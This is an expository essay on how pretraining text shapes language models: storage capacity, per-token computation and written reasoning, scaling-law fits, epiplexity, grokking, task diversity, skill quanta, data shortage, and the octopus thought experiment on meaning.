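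### How much the parameters can store

Researchers can measure how much a network stores by training it on data whose information content they can calculate. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated short biographies of invented people. Each person's birth date, chosen at random from 67,200 possibilities, takes 16 bits to specify, and a random birthplace, university, subject, employer and pronoun take about 32 more. The researchers then calculated from each trained network's accuracy how many bits it must have stored. Networks with a wide range of sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a network with 100 million parameters could store the facts about roughly 4 million of these people.

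Networks stored 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Useless text had a larger effect. When it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, networks stored one-twentieth as much about facts that appeared 100 times. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced that loss to a factor of two, because the networks could learn which kind of source was worth storing.

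*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, so one with 6.9 million parameters could hold roughly 36,000 sequences, however many it was trained on. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up, so it is only a rough guide.

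Even at the highest of these estimates, a current model is far too small to store its training text. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is about 0.002 bits for each training token. If a token has four characters and English has an entropy of 0.7 bits per character, each token contains about 2.8 bits of information that even a very good predictor couldn't guess. The model has room for about 1/1,500 of that, so it can store some passages word for word, but not most.

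This was less true of earlier models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, which by the same calculation leaves room for 2.1 bits per token. It probably stored far less, because the estimates come from networks trained on the same data many times, while pretraining usually uses most text only once or a few times.

Morris and colleagues also trained networks on increasing amounts of real text. The networks memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. With more text, they memorised less and their loss on new text began to fall. That loss was highest when the information in the training text roughly matched the network's capacity. One explanation is that a network that can no longer store passages separately has to use the same information for several of them.

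Limited storage may push networks towards general patterns, but a lower loss on new text doesn't show that those patterns are about the world. They could be shallow rules about which words follow which. Llama 3 8B can't store a copy of its training text, but at 50 bits per count, it could store more than 500 million counts of how often certain words follow others.

### How much computation a network can do per token

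Running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore does about 16 billion operations per token, whether the next word is "the" or the answer to a hard physics question. It does most of them in parallel, in a fixed number of layers, each of which can use only what earlier layers have produced. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer prompt increases the number of operations a network does in parallel but not the number of steps it can take in sequence.

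A transformer's fixed number of layers matters for problems in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a row of five cups is rearranged many times, and a network must work out where each cup ends up. The obvious method is to apply the moves in order. The network could instead combine the moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. But 128 moves would still take seven rounds, and longer lists would take more. Computer scientists widely conjecture that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem in one pass for lists of every length.

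*Ceiling of a Task* tests a version of this problem with 60 possible final arrangements. Small transformers that had to answer immediately did well on lists up to a certain length, which was greater for networks with more layers. On longer lists, their accuracy fell to chance. Networks that learned to write down the arrangement after every move solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers erased these notes before the networks answered, accuracy fell to chance again.

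Writing intermediate steps helps because each token that a network produces becomes part of the input for its next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that writing *T* intermediate tokens raises the number of successive steps a transformer can take from roughly its number of layers to *T*. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its intermediate tokens can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. These results concern what a transformer could do with the right parameters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions that such results don't show that training will find those parameters.

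Larger models also depend heavily on their written reasoning. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing it lowered the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points. This drop doesn't cleanly measure the limit on what a model can compute in a single pass, because post-training had taught these models to reason at length before answering, and nobody knows how well the best possible single pass would do on these problems.

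During pretraining, a network can't write out intermediate steps of its own, because it has to predict text that already exists. A textbook solution that shows every step makes prediction easier, since each line takes only a little computation to derive from the previous one. A paper that reports only the result of a three-hour calculation leaves those steps out, as does the transcript of the silent professor. If working out the answer takes more successive steps than the network has layers, the network can't do it the way the professor did. It has to recall a similar case, find a shortcut or spread its probability over several answers.

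This seriously limits premise 5 for long chains of reasoning, but much less for the other examples. Working out that Ann will look in the drawer takes few steps. He and colleagues note that a shallow computation may get nearly all cases of a problem right, even when some of them require many steps. And a model that learned individual steps from textbooks can combine them later, when it generates its own text.

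### Forecasting loss from size and data

Developers usually estimate the effect of size by training many small models and fitting a formula to their losses. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with over 400 models and then trained Chinchilla on the basis of the results. Their formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, the next term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the extra loss from limited data.

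The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of points in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the printed constants worse. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the predicted loss in nats per token is:

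| Part of the loss | Original constants, unrounded | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Limited parameters | 406.4/N^0.3392 = 0.085 | 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.081 |
| Limited data | 410.7/D^0.2849 = 0.142 | 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.075 |
| Total | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The totals differ by less than 3%, but the part that a bigger model and more data could remove is 0.227 nats with the original constants and 0.157 with the new ones. Under the refitted formula, doubling either Chinchilla's parameters or its data would lower its loss by 0.017 nats per token. Making both ten times larger, which takes a hundred times as much computation, would lower the loss by 0.088 nats per token.

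Doubling a model's size helps about as much as doubling its training data, so the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to increase both together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that this ratio holds under three ways of counting the models' parameters. Developers often train small models, such as Llama 3 8B, on far more data than that, because a small model takes less computation to run after training.

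E is extrapolated from the losses of one kind of network, so it may not equal the entropy of text. It would also include any errors that remain however large that kind of network is made.

The formula has a structural fault too. Since it adds separate terms for size and data, it implies that extra data helps a tiny model exactly as much as a huge one. In the experiments of *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), extra data helped larger models more. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raise the sum of the two terms to a power *k* before adding E, which lets size and data interact:

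L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The researchers used the new formula to predict the losses of models that were larger than any used for fitting and were trained on more data. The average error on their own models fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on another group's models it barely changed, from 2.5% to 2.3%. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that the new formula extrapolates better.

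No formula has fully replaced the old one, though. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe it as still arguably the most popular, but show that the usual data do little to determine its constants. For four published sets of results, they found constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then used the constants to predict how efficiently computation would reach a given loss at 300 times the largest training budget, and the predictions differed by factors of 14 to 146.

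Even a perfect forecast from the formula would only give average loss. The formula has no term for any particular ability, so it can't be used to predict whether or when a model will begin to track false beliefs.

### Structure for an observer with limited computation

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a measure of what the loss leaves out, the amount of structure that a learner takes in from its data. Choose a limit on computing time and consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. For each one, add the length of the program to the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. Then take the program P* with the smallest total:

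epiplexity = length of P*
time-bounded entropy = average of log₂ 1/P*(data)

Epiplexity is the number of bits of structure in data, while time-bounded entropy measures the part that still looks random. Random noise has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every outcome the same probability. An endlessly repeated pattern also has almost none, because a short program can predict it perfectly.

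Nobody can search through every program, so the paper estimates epiplexity from the training of neural networks. A rough method adds up how far the loss during training exceeds its final value. Suppose a network's loss on four successive blocks of 1,000 new tokens is 5, 4, 3.5 and 3 bits per token, and the finished network would have a loss of 3 on all of them. The estimate of how much the network absorbed is then the total excess, 2,000 + 1,000 + 500 = 3,500 bits.

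The time limit makes a large difference, as Conway's Game of Life illustrates. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. The only rule is that, at each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Yet the grid soon contains blocks that stay still, shapes that blink, and "gliders", groups of five live cells that travel diagonally.

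Suppose the task is to predict the grid after 1,000 steps. With enough time, a very short program can do this by applying the rule 1,000 times. A program with less time can recognise a glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps, and predict that it will be 250 cells further along unless it hits something. To cover collisions, the program also needs rules for what happens when a glider meets a block or another glider. The original rule contains no objects, speeds or collisions, but a predictor that doesn't have time to apply it over and over may need all of them, which makes its program longer.

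The paper hasn't proved that the Game of Life meets its formal definition of this effect. Its evidence comes from a simpler system called rule 54, which updates a row of cells and also produces moving patterns. The researchers compared networks that predicted a later row directly with networks that wrote out the rows in between. Direct prediction worked better when little computation was used for training, and its estimated epiplexity rose as computation increased. Above a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out the rows suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. These estimates show roughly how much the networks learned, but not which patterns they represented.

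If the same holds for text, limited computation is a reason to expect models of people and things. In principle, a sufficiently powerful computer might predict what someone will write by simulating the physics of their brain and surroundings, but no real predictor could do that. Treating the writer as a person with beliefs and aims gives some of the same predictions with much less computation, just as tracking gliders takes less computation than updating every cell.

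### Text compared with images

The paper also estimates how much structure different kinds of data contain, by training networks with up to 160 million parameters on equal numbers of tokens of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. Images contained the most information in total but had the least epiplexity, because more than 99% of their information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. An estimate for a trillion tokens of each kind, based on published scaling formulas, also found the most epiplexity in language. Converting images into tokens that describe larger features raised their epiplexity considerably, so part of the gap between images and text comes from how the images are encoded.

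Even for text, structure is a small part of the total information. With the refitted constants above, the paper's formula gives about 71 billion bits of structure in a trillion tokens, compared with about 2.7 trillion bits that remain unpredictable.

This may help explain why training on text gives models such broadly useful abilities. But epiplexity measures the total amount of structure, including spelling, surnames and website layouts, so a high figure for text doesn't establish that networks have learned about the world.

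A chess experiment gives some evidence that the extra structure can be useful. One network learned from records that gave the moves and then the final board, and another from records that gave the final board first. The second order is harder because the network has to work out how the game could have reached that position. It led to a higher loss but also higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the second network was about as good as the first at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which player was ahead.

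### When a cheap approximation is enough

But in the same experiment, the difference in epiplexity between the two orders disappeared when the networks were trained with little compute, probably because they learned only surface statistics that both orders share. A predictor with limited computation needs shortcuts, and the best one it can compute may not be a model of objects or people.

The computation needed to infer hidden facts can also grow too large very quickly. In one of the experiments on missing information mentioned earlier, networks had to predict the result of a cellular rule without seeing some of the starting cells. The computation they needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they were trying every combination. Ten hidden cells have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

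The definition of epiplexity gives a way to weigh the bits needed to describe a mechanism against the bits it saves. Suppose a mechanism for tracking beliefs takes 3 million bits to describe and saves 3 bits on each passage like the one about Ann's keys. Including it shortens the total once the data contain more than a million such passages. Now suppose a simpler rule, that anyone who left the room is mistaken, takes only 10,000 bits and gets 90% of the saving. Replacing that rule with the full mechanism saves only another 0.3 bits per passage, so it shortens the total only after about 10 million passages. Ordinary training doesn't minimise this total directly, so a real network might switch earlier, later or not at all.

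## How the amount and variety of training text change what is learned

More training text makes a network's predictions more accurate. It can also change the kind of rule the network uses, because the bits a rule saves add up over more text and can eventually exceed the bits needed to encode it. For example, a rule that takes a million bits to encode and lowers the average loss by 0.00001 bits per character gives a net saving only when the text is longer than 100 billion characters.

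| Characters of text | Bits the rule saves | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10,000 | −990,000 |
| 100 billion | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 10 trillion | 100,000,000 | +99,000,000 |

The shortest description of a billion characters of text, roughly 2,000 novels, leaves the rule out. For ten trillion characters, less than half of Olmo 3's pretraining text, including the rule shortens the rest of the description by a hundred times the rule's own length.

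The text also has to contain different cases. Suppose a general method of addition takes a million bits to store, and the answer to one sum takes 20. The answers to 10,000 different sums then take 200,000 bits, which is less than the method, while the answers to a million different sums take 20 million bits, which is far more. But if the million sums are the same 10,000 repeated a hundred times each, their answers still take only 200,000 bits, so the repetition doesn't make the general method any more worthwhile.

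These calculations hold for an ideal compressor, which ordinary training only approximates. The loss does not count the bits a rule takes up, so researchers have had to test whether real networks switch from lists to general methods as their data grow.

### Delayed generalisation in small networks

The best-known switch of this kind was a surprise finding in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of simple operations. One was division in a number system that wraps around at 97, where 3 divided by 5 is 20 because 5 × 20 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 20 comes after 19. The researchers trained it on half of the roughly 9,300 equations and tested it on the other half.

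Within 1,000 training steps, the network got almost all the training equations right but did no better than chance on equations it hadn't seen. It showed very little improvement on these until about step 100,000, but by step 1,000,000 it got nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement "grokking".

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In another table, for combining rearrangements of five objects, the network could generalise when trained on 25 to 30% of the entries, but removing each further 1% lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50%. With much more data there was hardly any delay, and accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose together. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised, even with 95% of the table, so the formula's regularity was no more use to it than noise.

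Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay to competition between two mechanisms in the same network, one that memorises examples and one that applies a general method. Developers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Reducing the loss tends to make parameters larger, because larger parameters give more extreme scores and so more confident answers. A mechanism is "efficient" if it produces large scores from small parameters. The network memorises first because memorising is quicker to learn, but every extra example makes memorising less efficient. The general method doesn't have to change when new examples arrive, so above some critical amount of data it is more efficient than memorising, and training gradually strengthens it and weakens memorisation. This resembles the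 break-even calculation, with the size of the parameters in place of bits.

The theory predicted two effects that nobody had reported, and Varma and colleagues then found both. Near the critical amount of data, a network generalised late and only partly, reaching 83% accuracy on unseen examples. A network that had already generalised went back to memorising when it continued training on a dataset well below the critical size, which no longer favoured the general method.

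Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also proves, for a simple mathematical model, that delayed generalisation can happen without weight decay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a recent survey in which each existing explanation fits some tasks and networks better than others.

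Across 297 training runs, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that doubling the share of the data used for training reduced the time to generalisation by about three quarters, while doubling the network's capacity reduced it by only 17%.

It is less clear whether anything like this happens in language models. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and needed an unusual set-up. Language models also train on most of their text only once or a few times, so they don't go through a long period of training on examples they have already learned.

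Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the effect in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss fell and stayed low. Scores on related test questions rose only later, and the delay was longer for passages that took longer to learn. During the delay, the model's internal processing of different passages became more alike, which suggests that it was learning methods that applied to more than one passage. But a low loss doesn't prove memorisation. Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that a model can reach a low loss on text it has not yet read, which earlier studies might have counted as generalisation.

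### How many different tasks a network needs

In the grokking experiments, every new equation increases both the amount and the variety of the data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

Each task in their study consists of eight hidden numbers. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and one output. The output is the sum of each input times its hidden number, plus a little random noise. With only two hidden numbers, 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 4 would give 6 − 4 = 2, plus noise. A transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. Every run used 128 million training sequences, but these came from a small number of tasks in some runs and a very large number in others.

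Two ideal predictors can do this. A memorising predictor stores the full list of training tasks and identifies which of them fit the examples. A general predictor estimates the hidden numbers from the examples alone, using ridge regression, a standard statistical method. The memorising predictor does better on the training tasks because it has fewer possibilities to consider, but it does badly on tasks that aren't on its list.

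With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. With more tasks it became more like the general predictor, and with tens of thousands it solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of sequences per task without adding tasks. The effect depended on how varied the data already were. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra data made the network more like the memorising predictor and worse at new tasks, but with 32,768 tasks or more, it made the network better at them.

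Above this threshold, the network learned the general method even though memorising the training tasks would have given a lower loss on them. This complicates the original argument that training produces general abilities because they lower the loss. Something else favoured the general method here, perhaps a built-in bias towards simpler solutions, and it helped that the network never reached the lowest possible loss.

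The threshold also rose slowly as the tasks became more complicated. It was roughly 16,000 tasks when each task had eight hidden numbers, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. A network may therefore learn a general method from a tiny sample of the cases it applies to. Smaller networks had lower thresholds, as one would expect if they run out of room for the list sooner.

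Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked how long networks keep the general method. They trained transformers on the same kind of problem and on two others, such as working out the mix of balls in an urn from the balls drawn so far. A formula with three fitted constants predicted most of the networks' behaviour:

log-odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

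Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants γ and α set how quickly the evidence from training builds up, and ΔK includes a third constant.

The first term is a benefit that grows with training and the second is a fixed penalty, as in the break-even calculation. But in these experiments the list has the larger penalty, so the general method is favoured early on and the list is favoured only after enough training on the same tasks. More varied data make the list longer and reduce its advantage, so the switch to memorising comes much later or perhaps never. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula accounts for with a smaller penalty for complexity.

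Wurgaft and colleagues dispute one of the earlier findings. Even with a great many tasks, their networks drifted slowly towards memorising, whereas Raventós and colleagues had found that extra training above the threshold only made networks more general. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, suggest how both could be right. They trained small transformers on sequences from different random processes and found evidence of two thresholds:

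- With few processes, the network memorises them, because that mechanism forms first.
- With more, it learns a general method, then abandons it for memorising after further training.
- Above a second threshold, it seems to keep the general method indefinitely, probably because it can't store so many processes.

The second threshold is partly an extrapolation from how the time before the switch lengthens as processes are added.

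"Memorising" in these studies means inferring which known source a new sequence comes from, not reciting training text. A language model might similarly recognise a writer from a few sentences, but if it knew only a thousand writers, it would misjudge anyone else. The general method corresponds to working out an unfamiliar writer's habits from the text itself. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web pages, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, so these experiments can't show which side of a threshold language models are on. They do make it plausible that models learn the general method because their training text is varied, and not just because there is more of it.

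### Skills in order of usefulness

Predicting web text takes a huge number of skills, some of which are useful far more often than others. Closing a bracket helps on many pages, while knowing how a rare disease develops helps on very few. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) proposes that a network learns in separate pieces, or "quanta", each of which is a fact, a method or some other skill that the network either has or lacks. It also proposes that training adds the most often useful quanta first.

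This simple picture is enough to produce a smooth scaling law. Rank the skills from most to least used, and suppose that the share of predictions that need skill number *k* follows a power law:

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose also that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed. Once a network has learned the first *n* skills, its remaining excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others. Adding up p_k for every *k* above *n* gives approximately

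excess loss ∝ n^−α

Now suppose that a network needs τ examples to learn a skill. A dataset of D examples contains about D × p_k that use skill *k*, so the last skill it can teach is the one for which D × p_n = τ. This makes *n* proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and therefore

excess loss ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

If α is 0.4, a model trained on ten times as much data learns about five times as many skills, and its excess loss roughly halves. A smooth curve like the one in the scaling formula can therefore be an average over many separate gains.

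Michaud and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 500 tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd. Task frequencies followed the power law, so some tasks were much more common than others. Networks typically went from guessing to solving a task once they had a certain amount of data, and rarer tasks needed more. The average loss, however, fell smoothly as the amount of data grew.

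The results for language are messier. The researchers compared the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. Some tokens became predictable suddenly at a particular model size, but most improved at several sizes. They suggest this is because predicting most tokens depends on several skills. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a single skill that improved gradually would produce the same pattern.

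The fitted exponents don't match the theory well either. If excess loss falls with the number of parameters with exponent α, then under the theory it should fall with the amount of data with exponent α/(α+1). The refitted Chinchilla constants give 0.348 for parameters, which implies 0.258 for data, but the fitted value for data is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. In some conditions this model predicts equal exponents for parameters and training steps, which is closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim to explain scaling fully.

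The order in which skills are learned depends on their prerequisites as well as their frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites experiments in which language models learned component tasks before tasks that combine them, and others in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. For example, a network could learn the arithmetic behind the doctor's alibi from timetables. A network trained on more varied text can therefore learn a skill that very little of that text uses.

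Developers can also change the order of learning by choosing the text. Suppose a method of proof appears in one of every million passages. A network that needs 1,000 examples to learn it would have to train on a billion passages. If developers select text in which the method is ten times as common, 100 million are enough. This is a good reason to finish pretraining on a smaller, selected mix, as Olmo 3's developers did. A model trained this way may be much better at mathematics than its loss on ordinary web pages suggests.

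### Facts and procedures

Facts need repetition in a way that procedures don't. A page that explains how to calculate the slope of a line is useful for every pair of points, but a page that mentions an obscure chemist's birthplace helps predict text about that chemist and hardly anyone else. The networks that learned invented biographies stored less when each fact appeared fewer times. Learning rare facts therefore takes a large amount of text. If the chemist's birthplace comes up once in every 10 billion tokens, it will appear about 30 times in the 300 billion tokens used to train Pythia and about 600 times in Olmo 3's 6 trillion.

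*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this difference in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The study used influence functions, which estimate from the network's parameters how much each training document raised or lowered the probability of a given answer. An exact measurement would require retraining the model without each document, which is impractical for millions of documents. The study ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each of 80 questions per model, half factual and half simple mathematics.

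For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For mathematics they almost never did:

| Questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but the researchers found them in documents that had less influence.

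Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Many of them explained the formula for slope, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), or contained a program to calculate it. At least one such document was among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. Factual questions mostly did not share helpful documents in this way.

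This suggests that the models learned a method from many examples of it instead of looking up stored answers. But the overlap was only between questions of the same type. Documents that helped with slopes didn't generally help with arithmetic, so the study is not evidence of a single, general ability to reason. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple mathematics. Ruis and colleagues also ignored the influence of later training, which the models had been through before they produced the answers.

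Code seems particularly useful, though its effect isn't purely positive. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites popular with programmers, were about ten times as common among the most influential documents for mathematical questions as in the training data, and other sources of code were about twice as common. Code was also unusually common among the documents that made the right answers less likely.

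Programs and worked solutions are useful training text because they show steps that other documents leave implicit and apply the same steps to many different values. They may also help a model with subjects they don't cover. According to *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), earlier researchers found that pretraining on code is highly effective, probably because code builds large structures out of smaller ones. Another group found that text in artificial formal languages, which follow strict rules but aren't about anything, helped more per token than ordinary language in training a 1-billion-parameter model.

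*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short warm-up on abstract data of this kind improved later training on language, code and mathematics. Such data contain no facts about people or the physical world, so the improvement must come from something more general, such as ways of copying, matching or keeping track of nested structures. A network that predicts text about the world well has therefore learned more than facts, and it could have learned some of this from text that isn't about the world.

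### When text runs short

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, developers are rapidly running out of high-quality human text on the internet. The survey cites a 2024 study in which Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable supply of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same rate. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 5% of the central estimate. Text that teaches rare skills is likely to run out much sooner than text in general.

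The simplest response to a shortage of new text is to train on the same text again. For an ideal compressor, a second copy of a document adds almost no information, because a short instruction to repeat the document would encode it. Real networks learn only part of what they could from a passage the first time, so repetition helps at first. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to four passes over the same text was nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

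Later work got more out of repeated text by changing how models are trained. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. The best method combined repeated passes, larger models, stronger measures against memorisation, and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. The standard method would need about five times as much text to match the lowest loss this method was estimated to reach with 200 million tokens. A single model one-eighth the size of the ensemble, trained to imitate it, kept most of the ensemble's benefit.

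These are large savings, but 200 million tokens is only 1/30,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining text. The paper's formulas predict that the advantage will persist with more data. If so, more computation could partly make up for a shortage of text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that grokking may offer another way around the shortage, since small networks eventually learned general rules when trained for a very long time on the same data. There is little evidence for this. In the small tables, thousands of examples follow one rule, whereas a collection of web pages contains a vast number of rules, many with only a few examples each. Below the critical amount of data, longer training doesn't produce the general rule, and in the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues it eventually caused networks to switch from the general method to memorising.

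Developers can also train on synthetic text, written by other language models, to supply some of what ordinary text lacks. A model can spell out the reasoning that the physics professor left unwritten, or restate a rare fact in a hundred different ways, which gives a network more chances to store it. But if the model writing the text hasn't stored the chemist's birthplace, generating more text will supply it only by luck.

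Synthetic text also carries over the errors of the model that wrote it. If that model chose between "he" and "she" at random in stories about Janelle, about half of its stories would use the wrong pronoun, and a network that learned to predict them perfectly would make the same mistake just as often. In mathematics and programming, developers can remove many errors by checking the answers or running the code. They have no comparable check for whether a character's motives make sense or a historical account is true.

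## What text leaves out, and the difference between prediction and truth

A network can't learn from text what never gets into text, however much text there is. Several objections to the argument would therefore apply even to a network that predicted text perfectly. Text may not connect words to things, and the same text may fit more than one account of what caused it. Text also leaves out much of what the writer could see, and some text is false.

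### The octopus and the bear

The best-known objection is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

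The octopus handles small talk well because a reply only has to fit the messages before it. When A describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only reuse things B has written in similar exchanges, such as "Cool idea". Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

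Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, and those intentions are about something outside language. They argue that a model can't learn this relation from training data that contain only expressions. More messages wouldn't help, because people keep finding new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

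The story supports the conclusions that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects and that its replies would eventually go wrong. Only the second is about prediction, and it is the weaker of the two, because a learner that finds general rules doesn't need to memorise every reply. When Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give usable advice. Post-training may explain part of the improvement, but the training data for language models also contains far more about bears than two islanders would ever write.

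Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, ask how the octopus's access to the islands differs from our access to viruses and quarks, which nobody perceives directly. They argue that knowledge can serve as evidence for more knowledge, even for someone who never had the original experience. Newton, for example, could infer his law of gravity from Kepler's ellipses without having made the observations behind them. Similarly, a learner could build on the knowledge people have written down. Gomes and Shyam concede that this covers only knowledge people can state, not skills like riding a bicycle.

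The comparison with quarks is imperfect because a physicist reading about them already knows from ordinary life what a collision is, whereas the octopus starts with no word connected to anything. It can learn how words relate to one another, and this may be enough to connect some of them to things. It could probably identify the number words, for example, because the islanders' sums would follow the same arithmetic as the fish it counts. Language models' internal maps of towns and colours are further evidence that text preserves a good deal of the world's structure. A network could use this structure to predict text accurately and still be unable to recognise a coconut.

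### What a learner can work out from assertions

Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never shown the inputs or outputs of any program. They argue that it could not learn what happens when a program runs. Critics replied that code contains tests, such as a line that sets *x* to 3 followed by one that asserts that *x* equals 3. Programmers usually write assertions that are true, so these lines contain some information about what the code does.

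Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from assertions. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the answers are enough for the learner to interpret equal expressions the same way. To interpret "2+2", it checks all possible expressions in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value, which is "4". It also gets "4" for "1+3", so it can tell that the two sums are equal without knowing what a number is.

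The method can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues construct programs that check whether a number *n* is less than a hidden constant M, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner tests 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and all three are less than M. M could then be infinite or 1,000,001. However many numbers the learner tries, some finite M will fit all the results, so the learner can never establish that "*n* is less than M" is always true.

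This standard is strict because the learner has to be right about every *n*, however large. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs quickly by repeatedly halving the range. For a limit of a million, about 20 questions are enough. A person who could run the programs but not look up M would have the same difficulty, so it isn't specific to text.

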